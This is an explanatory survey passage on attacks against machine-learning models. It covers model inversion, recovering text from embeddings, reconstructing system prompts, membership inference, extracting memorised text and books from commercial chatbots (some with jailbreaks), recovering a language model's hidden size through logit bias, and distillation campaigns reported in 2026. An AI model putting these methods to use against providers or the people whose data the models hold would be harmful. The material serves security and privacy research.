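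Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, investigated why the generator helps so much. They looked at the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the classifier's score for the target class, and found that it was mostly noise. The generator can change an image only in certain ways, such as turning the head or widening the jaw. Translating the pixel changes into changes of *z* discards those the generator cannot make, including most of the noise.

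The team measured how much of the classifier's signal points in a direction the generator can follow, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a generator with *k* inputs and an image with *d* numbers, a random direction scores about √(*k*/*d*). With 100 inputs and a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, that is √(100/12,288), or 0.09. Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random directions. Classifiers the team trained to score higher were easier to invert. Averaging the signal over several slightly altered copies of the image also improved existing attacks.

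Peng and colleagues assume white-box access, but a generator also lets black-box attacks use fewer queries. An attacker who nudges each of the generator's 100 inputs up and down needs 200 queries per step, compared with 20,600 in the 2015 attack. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several other black-box methods that use the scores, including one that trains the generator together with a copy of the target.

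**Inversion from labels alone.** The 2015 team found that rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped its black-box attack. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) inverted models using only the predicted labels.

The attacker first finds a vector *z* from which the generator produces a face that the classifier labels with the target's name, say Maria, and then tests points on a sphere around *z*. Suppose *z* has only two numbers and is currently (0, 0). The classifier still answers "Maria" at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not at (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The attacker moves *z* away from the two points that lost the label, towards (1, 1). When every point on the sphere keeps the label, the attacker enlarges the sphere and repeats the test. The search ends far from any boundary with other people's labels, where the generated face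 is likely to be a typical image of Maria.

While testing a defence in 2026, Jin and colleagues ran this attack on a face classifier and reported a success rate of 73% without the defence.

In 2023, Ngoc-Bao Nguyen and colleagues used model extraction as the first half of an inversion attack. They trained substitute models on the target's labels and then ran a white-box inversion attack on the substitutes, which beat the earlier label-only attack by more than 15% on every benchmark they tried. Returning only labels, with or without encryption, therefore does not guarantee that a provider's training data is safe from inversion.

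Labels can also reveal an attribute, as doses do. Jin and colleagues describe a health service that tells a user whether insulin is advisable. Someone who sees the answer and knows the user's other details can query the service with those details and every possible body mass index, and keep the values that produce the same answer. If the answer changes at some value, the attacker learns whether the user's index is above or below that value.

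### What counts as success

Recent papers usually score each reconstruction with a separate classifier that can recognise the same people, and count a success when its top prediction is the target. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reports 88% by this measure for an undefended ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, trained on FaceScrub, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

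That number is not comparable with the 75% from 2015. The machine chose among several hundred people, while the human judges chose among six answers. But the human test is closer to the harm, because the judges were deciding whether two pictures looked like the same person. A machine may accept a picture that no human would. *IdDecoder* (Le and Carlsson, 2023) generated faces that looked clearly different from a given person but that a face-recognition system would still treat as the same one.

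**Typical images and actual records.** A high score also does not show whether the attacker has recovered an actual record or a typical image. Some researchers hold that inversion recovers only a representative example of each class, according to *SoK*, a comparison of ten reconstruction attacks (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). If each class is one person, that example is a portrait of them, but a typical image of melanoma identifies no patient.

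Torp and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They shuffled the labels in the training set so that the names no longer matched the faces, then trained a network until it had memorised 99.6% of the wrong names. Inversion failed despite this memorisation because no label had a typical face for the search to find.

They also trained networks on photographs from which they had deleted more than 97% of the pixels. These networks could not have memorised the missing parts, but the attack reconstructed the faces about as well as before.

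The two experiments distinguish inversion from memorisation. A successful inversion shows that the classifier has learned what a person looks like, but it is poor evidence of whether any particular photograph can be recovered. A provider therefore cannot rely on inversion tests to find out whether its model has memorised individual records.

Attacks that do recover individual records usually need more access than a prediction service gives. Only two of the ten that Wen and colleagues compare work with black-box access. One trains a network to reconstruct an image from the classifier's scores for it. The other reconstructs new training examples by comparing the model's scores before and after the provider updates it. The earlier example of the average over ten patients works the same way.

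**Disagreement between measures.** Wen and colleagues found no agreed way to define or score data reconstruction. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, inverted three image classifiers that sort pictures into ten everyday categories, such as animals and vehicles. Scored with a second classifier, the reconstructions from the VGG16 network were the least accurate.

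The team then had vision-language models describe the pictures in words, and combined four scores into one. VGG16 leaked the most on the combined score, because the descriptions revealed its categories even when the pictures were poor.

Attackers who have the model's parameters achieve the highest success rates. Torp and colleagues tested only white-box attacks on high-resolution images, which they describe as the central setting in current research. The black-box evidence comes largely from smaller images. The 2015 photographs had about 10,000 pixels, and Kahla's and Nguyen's teams used faces 64 pixels wide. The 88% is therefore an estimate of what a thief with a stolen copy of the model could do, and a paying client of a face-recognition service would probably do worse.

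Time also limits model inversion. Shumaker and colleagues ran one generative method at three settings against a single network with ten categories. The lightest setting took about 12 hours and the middle one about 37, even though they could read the network's parameters.

### Recovering an input from an embedding or an answer

The attacks described so far target training data. Closely related methods recover the input to a single query, or text the provider has added to it.

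Face-recognition systems usually store an embedding of each face instead of the photograph. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (Wenger, Falzon and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs faces from such embeddings and tests whether commercial recognition systems and human judges can identify the people. In the worst case, identification succeeded about four times as often as random guessing would. Le and Carlsson's tool also starts from an embedding and needs only black-box access to the system that made it.

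A text embedding can reveal nearly all of the original text. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings. An embedding of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, takes up about 24,600 bits. A 32-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 480 bits, so the embedding has ample room for the whole passage.

Their method starts with a trained model's first guess at the text. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding service, compares the result with the target embedding, and gives both embeddings to a second model, which revises the guess. After several rounds, the two embeddings are almost the same. The attacker needs black-box access to the service that produced the target embedding, which the service's clients have by definition.

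A company that builds a product on a language model usually places confidential instructions, the system prompt, ahead of the customer's message. The simplest attack is to ask the model to repeat them. In another 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token, so the attack does not require the model to repeat the prompt. For a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the network recovered 27% of prompts exactly. In 2024 Collin Zhang, Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov reconstructed prompts from the text of ordinary answers, without any probabilities.

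The effect of secure inference on these attacks depends on whose input the attacker is trying to recover. The system prompt, like the weights, is part of the provider's input to the computation. Every answer depends on the prompt, so encryption does not stop a client from using the answers to infer it.

The client's own text is safer, because the provider gets no output to invert, but the client can easily lose that protection afterwards. For example, a law firm might use secure inference to compute embeddings of its case files, then store the embeddings unencrypted with a company that runs its document search. If that company can also query the embedding service, it can recover much of the text of the files.

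## Detecting training records and extracting memorised text

Model inversion mostly recovers what is typical of a class, while membership inference and training-data extraction target particular records. Membership inference tests whether a known record was in the training data, and training-data extraction recovers memorised passages.

### Testing a record with reference models

Training fits a model's outputs to its training examples, so the model is usually more confident on those examples than on new ones. Researchers measure this with the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 if *p* is 0.99 and 0.69 if *p* is 0.5. The simplest attack guesses that every record with a loss below some threshold was in the training data.

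A low loss can also mean that the record is easy. Almost any classifier recognises a clear photograph of a ship, whether or not it trained on that photograph. The attacker therefore needs an estimate of how confident the model would be if it had not trained on the record, and can get one by training other models.

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced this idea in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on data similar to the target's training data, using the same commercial service if possible. They query each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of records it has not seen, and label the outputs "in" or "out". They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart and apply it to the target's output for the record they want to test.

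In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues refined the method by estimating how much each record affects a model's confidence. Their likelihood-ratio attack has four steps.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of data, half of which include the record.
2. They note each model's confidence *p* in the correct label and convert it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which roughly follow a normal distribution.
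3. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds, separately for models that trained on the record and models that did not.
4. They query the target and calculate how much more likely its log-odds are under the first distribution than under the second.

Suppose the log-odds average 5 for models that trained on a record and 2 for models that did not, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target returns a confidence of 0.99, its log-odds are about 4.6, a value 27 times as likely if the target trained on the record as if it did not. For an easier record, the averages might be 5 and 4.5. The same confidence is then about equally likely either way, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

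Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most tests. A classifier for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 took six minutes to train, so training all 256 would take about a day on one machine. The attacker trains the models on their own computers and can reuse them for other records. They need to query the target only once or twice per record, so secure inference does not prevent the attack if the client receives confidence scores.

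### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 patients, and an attacker tries to tell those patients apart from 1,000 others. Attack A identifies 10 of the training patients with certainty and flips a coin for everybody else. On average, it classifies 1,005 of the 2,000 people correctly, or 50.25%. Attack B classifies 60% of each group correctly.

Attack B is less useful than it looks. It flags 600 people who were in the training data and 400 who were not, and the attacker cannot tell which flags are false, whereas attack A identifies ten people with certainty. In practice, people in the training data are often a small minority of those tested. If the attacker tests 100,000 people, including the same 1,000 patients, attack B flags 600 patients and 39,600 others, so only 1.5% of its flags are correct.

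Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of training records it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly labels as training records). They compared earlier attacks with their own on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Training images identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
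|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as Shokri and colleagues used them | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Guessing only on the most unusual images | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The third attack has the worst average accuracy but identifies seven times as many training images as the shadow-model attack. The loss threshold works better for showing that an image was not in the training data. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, the threshold was right only 48% of the time.

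Overfitting, when a model does much better on its training data than on new data, makes these attacks easier. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the success of the likelihood-ratio attack correlates closely with the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. A developer can calculate that ratio without running an attack.

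### Tests on language models

A large language model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, among billions of others, so any single text should have little effect on it. Until 2025, researchers could not tell whether attacks on such models failed because the models retained too little of each text or because the attacks were weak.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this by training more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. When a model made one pass through the amount of data considered optimal for its size, the likelihood-ratio attack never reached 0.7.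 It reached 0.75 on one model that made a single pass through a smaller set of about a million texts. Training one model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired thousands of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated an official training stage of 50 billion tokens with the chosen documents inserted. For comparison, they had the model the institute had already released from the original run, which was trained without those insertions.

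Inserting a document into the training data once usually made the model assign it a higher probability, and the increase was larger than for the document it was paired with in 85% of pairs. But with one threshold for all kinds of text, the attack identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1 in 500 of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of those the attack flagged would be false positives.

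Groups of documents were much easier to detect, because averaging cancels much of the noise. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting the insertion. Repeated documents were also much easier to detect. The share of scientific papers identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, though the last two figures come from only about 100 pairs each.

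All these attacks use the probability of every token, which many chat services do not return. The best ones also need a similar model that was not trained on the text. Without such a reference model, the attacks on OLMo did little better than chance.

### Proof that a text was used in training

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies want to show that a company trained a model on their work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a membership test cannot show this for a commercial model. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, the chance of getting the same result if the company had not used the text. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model without the text, but outsiders do not have the training data and could not afford the computation.

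Claimants can instead test the model on texts written after it was trained, which it cannot have seen. But newer texts differ from the training texts in other ways, such as the events and dates they mention. Debeshee Das and others showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could separate newer texts from training texts better than the published attacks.

An unpublished draft of the same article is a closer comparison, but other websites may quote or discuss the published version, so the model can learn about it without training on the article itself.

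The OLMo experiment shows how large such indirect effects can be. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the new model also assigned higher probability to other papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted. This increase was nearly twice as large as the additional increase from inserting a paper. A claimant who compared a physics paper with unrelated texts could therefore mistake the effect of training on other physics texts for evidence that the model had trained on that paper.

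*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes producing a list of training texts while controlling the risk of false identifications, instead of deciding each case separately. Banaei and colleagues tried a similar procedure, allowing 5% of the listed documents to be wrong. When they used their basic score and a single procedure for all kinds of text, it listed no documents. Their 13-pair test provides much stronger evidence, but it requires similar documents known to be outside the training data, which an author who has published all their work does not have.

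*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a high score cannot distinguish a model trained on a particular record from one trained on near-copies of it. This may matter little to a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her text, but it matters to a database owner who claims that the company took the text from a particular database.

Even tests of the broader claim, that the model trained on the text or something very similar, can be manipulated. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how someone can plant text on public websites so that a test wrongly shows that an honest developer used a work. Planted text can also make a test miss a work that the developer did use.

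Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. The first uses a random string hidden in each text before publication. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and the model later ranks that number among the 1,000 most likely of the billion possibilities. If the newspaper chose the number independently of everything in the training data, the chance of this happening by luck is at most one in a million. The second uses a statistical watermark, also added before publication. The third, which also works for texts already published, is to get the model to reproduce a long passage.

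### Extracting text from ChatGPT

An extraction attack needs only generated text, which clients receive from secure-inference services too. The attacker follows three steps.

1. They generate a large number of outputs from varied prompts.
2. They rank the outputs by how likely they are to be memorised. One method compares the model's loss on a text with the size of the text after ordinary file compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so this helps to separate memorised passages from text that is simply predictable.
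3. They check the best candidates against known text, for example with a web search.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and others used this method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and confirmed about 600 memorised passages by searching for them by hand. These made up roughly 0.00001% of the training data.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, suspected that most of the memorised text had gone unnoticed because checking for it was slow. They automated the check with an index that quickly searches the training data of open models, and counted only matches of at least 50 consecutive tokens. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in a comparison with news articles written after the training data was collected, and they doubled that length to set the minimum. When they generated a billion tokens from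 each of nine open models, between 0.1% and 1.4% of the output was memorised. That came to several hundred thousand different 50-token sequences for the smallest models and 2.9 million for the largest.

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first seemed much safer because only 0.02% of its output matched known text under ordinary prompts. But Nasr and colleagues found a kind of prompt that raised this rate 150-fold by making the model abandon its chatbot style and produce text like that of a raw language model. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

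OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. Of 494 outputs that they also searched for by hand, 150 appeared on the internet but only 70 in their collection. They estimated that an attacker with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte, assuming that ChatGPT memorises in a similar pattern to a much smaller open model.

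The prompt worked only on that model. The team told OpenAI about it in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

### Extracting whole books

Later attacks have extracted whole works, not just scattered passages, and images as well as text. Wang and Luan list a 2023 attack that recovered training images from diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to extract 13 books from four commercial models. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Two models refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table gives the results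 for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

This famous book was an extreme case. Most attempts on copyrighted books extracted 10% or less. The attack failed on a novel published after the models were trained, as expected. The companies have since released newer models.

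Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can also bring out memorised text. Liu and Mireshghallah fine-tuned three leading models to turn plot summaries into full prose (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). They report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as real extraction but rejects the 85–90% figure, which counts any match of five words or more. The models produced about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so common phrases were bound to match. The summaries in the prompts could also reveal some of the wording. Cooper wrote the critique because people planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the study.

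An experiment by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, supports the objection to short matches. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. Its next 10 tokens matched the original in 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages written later, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

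Cooper and colleagues also distinguished what a model has memorised from what an attacker can realistically extract. They compared the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with its probabilities for a later novel by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least likely memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

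### Risks to individuals and tendencies of models

Most results on language models describe a model's general tendency to memorise. An AUC of 0.7 is an average over many texts, and a memorised share of 1% does not show whose texts were memorised. Even the books that Ahmed and colleagues extracted are a poor guide to a private person's risk, because popular books and quotations from them appear many times on the web.

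The ChatGPT attack also revealed personal information. Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 of its outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers, email addresses or birthdays, belonging to dozens of people. Someone whose contact details appear in an output is exposed even if the model rarely repeats its training data.

The likelihood-ratio attack on image classifiers can also identify individual records with few false positives, although the records in those tests were pictures of everyday objects. On language models, its result for a single text is less stable. Hayes and colleagues found that many of its membership predictions could flip if the target model was trained on the same data in a different order, even when the AUC hardly changed.

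They also found that a text can be detectable without being extractable. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, but extracting even the easiest of these would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A provider that has tested only for extraction can therefore still reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Differential privacy limits both risks by restricting how much any one record can affect the model.

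## Model copying on commercial services

Most of the extraction experiments described so far ran on the researchers' own machines. Researchers have also attacked commercial services, mostly using their own models or with the company's permission, and have published the number of queries, the cost and the quality of the result. Providers and governments have accused competitors of copying models on a far larger scale, but have published little of their evidence.

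### Attacks on BigML and Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues tested their model-copying methods on the online services of BigML and Amazon. They uploaded public datasets to their own accounts, had the services train models on them, and then queried the models as any client could. All four copies in the table matched the originals on every input tested. The researchers reported the results to both companies in February 2016.

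| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Nearly all of this time was spent waiting for answers, which took about half a second each at BigML. The larger of the two Amazon attacks would cost about 15 cents at the price mentioned earlier. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 predictions, depending on the customer's subscription, so 4,013 queries would cost between 40 cents and $20.

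Amazon documented only part of how its service worked, so the team also had to deduce the type of model from the service's outputs. The attack on Amazon also revealed summary statistics about the training data.

The team copied only its own models, so the tests show that a client could have stolen someone else's model but do not show that anyone did. On some services, the thief could be the customer who supplied the training data. Amazon and Google did not let customers download the models they had trained, so a customer who extracted a copy could stop paying for predictions.

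### Why a language model's outputs reveal its size

Language models are far too large for these methods, except for the last layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found this exception in early 2024.

To choose each token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of the list is the model's hidden size, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. The last layer multiplies the hidden state *s* by a table of weights *W* to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

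*z* = *Ws*

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden state. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so it calculates 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers.

Suppose a toy model has a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. From a hidden state (*a*, *b*), it computes the logits *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
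|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The client sees only the logits. The third set is twice the first plus the second, and the logits for any other prompt will also be a combination of the first two sets. If the hidden size were 4, the client could find four sets of logits, none of which was a combination of the others. Here it can find only two, so the hidden size is 2.

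For a real model, the client puts the logits from many prompts side by side as the columns of a table *Q*. The hidden states, which the client cannot see, form the columns of another table *S*, and *Q* = *WS*. The rank of a table is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and *W* has only as many columns as the hidden size *h*, so

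rank(*Q*) ≤ *h*

The two are equal once the client has collected enough varied outputs, provided that the model makes use of its full hidden size.

Because of rounding, no real output is an exact combination of others. The client therefore calculates the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where these values drop to the level of rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. As they collected more outputs, the number of large singular values rose to 2,048 and then stopped. The method found the hidden size to within one for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only that many of its dimensions.

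The same calculation also recovers the last layer, *W*, but multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* table. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because a model could mix up the numbers in its hidden state, undo the mixing in the last layer, and give the same answers. In LLaMA 7B, *W* has about 131 million entries and the unknown table has about 17 million, so the attacker still learns most of what the layer contains. But the layer makes up less than 2% of the model's parameters.

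### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's service returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let clients add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this option to ban words or steer the output.

Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5 and an unlikely token has a logit of 1, which the client wants to find. The client adds 10 to the unlikely token's logit, which raises it to 11 and puts the token among the top five. The two tokens' log probabilities now differ by 11 − 5 = 6. Subtracting the 10 gives −4, so the client knows that the unlikely token's original logit is 4 below the other token's.

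Each query can measure four tokens in this way, so a full output from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. An attacker who wants only the hidden size can measure fewer tokens, as long as the number measured is larger than the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by reading the scores at several positions in one answer. They also found methods that use only the chosen token and the logit bias, without probabilities. The most precise of these needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method they used on OpenAI's models.

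OpenAI permitted an attack on five models that were available on 1 January 2024 and confirmed that the attack had found the right size for each one.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
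| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reports recovering the last layer of only two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The researchers checked the result against the real weights with OpenAI's help, then deleted the data. OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models.

Finlayson and colleagues made their own estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's embedding size for under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and a few hundred faulty outputs would explain the higher count. OpenAI's service also made the measurement harder by returning slightly different probabilities for the same query.

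Most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably did too. The total could be much higher if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI has not published the figure, so this estimate is much less certain than the sizes in the table.

Carlini and colleagues say they were the first to extract precise information from a deployed transformer. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because the model's earlier steps are not linear. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines the related theoretical question of whether an attacker can efficiently copy a whole model of a simpler kind.

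Finlayson and colleagues also thought the harm to providers was small, because a competitor cannot improve its own model by knowing the hidden size of someone else's. Two different models almost never share the same set of possible outputs, so the set can identify a model. They see this as a benefit for customers, who could use it to notice that a provider had quietly replaced a model. A developer could also use it to find out whether a company was selling the developer's open model under another name.

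This attack could need far fewer queries against secure inference. Carlini and colleagues treat a service that returns every logit as an artificial starting point, but some secure-inference protocols do return every logit, because they skip the softmax step. With a hidden size of 4,096, a client of such a protocol would need slightly more than 4,096 queries to recover the last layer, compared with about 100 million for a client who sees five scores per query and measures four tokens at a time. The protocol's rounding would have to be fine enough, but the attack already works on open models that run on 16-bit numbers.

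### How OpenAI and Google responded

Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable before they published it. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times as much if clients cannot set a logit bias and see the probabilities in the same request.

Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the extra cost of collecting full outputs without probabilities. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that collecting enough full outputs to determine the last layer's output space would cost about $16,000 without probabilities and about $500 with them. But only one person has to pay this, because if they publish the results, anyone else can reconstruct a new full output with a small fraction of the queries otherwise needed.

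Some services still return scores for a few tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes of an input that the query had not asked about. This result shows that even a short list of scores can reveal more about the input than the answer does, but it does not concern the model's weights.

### Copying campaigns reported in 2026

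An attacker can train a copy on a model's answers without any scores, as the student-model experiments showed. In February 2026, several American providers reported that competitors were copying their models this way. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, Computer Weekly reported.

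*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published by Anthropic on 23 February 2026, gave the most detailed account. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms of service prohibit this use.

In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The figures for all four companies are in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that works on technological competition with China.

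| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce text like the reasoning traces that providers withhold. Others asked Claude to grade answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

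The US government has backed the American companies. A White House memo, reported by ASIS International, accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

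OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain the protected reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI gives clients this reasoning only in encrypted form. The operators got the models to write it out in readable answers. OpenAI says they "did not break our encryption, compromise a database" or get direct access to stored conversations. The encryption worked as designed, but the models needed to read the reasoning to continue their work, so they could also repeat it.

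*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the first activity in the attack on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but does not know whether all of it was connected. It has since fixed the fault and says that other companies' models have the same weakness.

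### How far the attributions can be checked

Providers can count the requests they receive, so they are in a good position to notice when thousands of accounts send similar prompts. Nobody outside the companies has checked the counts, and SCSP treats them as allegations. SCSP's headline total of 44.8 million exchanges is slightly lower than the sum of the four figures in the table, 45.35 million.

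Linking the accounts to a particular company is harder. Anthropic says it did so with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These specific claims would be easy to test with the underlying records, but Anthropic has not published them. Just Security notes that OpenAI's disclosure to a congressional committee describes similar conduct by DeepSeek. This gives Anthropic's claims some support, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

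OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. It told Johnson that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". This is plausible, since details could help future attackers, but readers have only the company's word.

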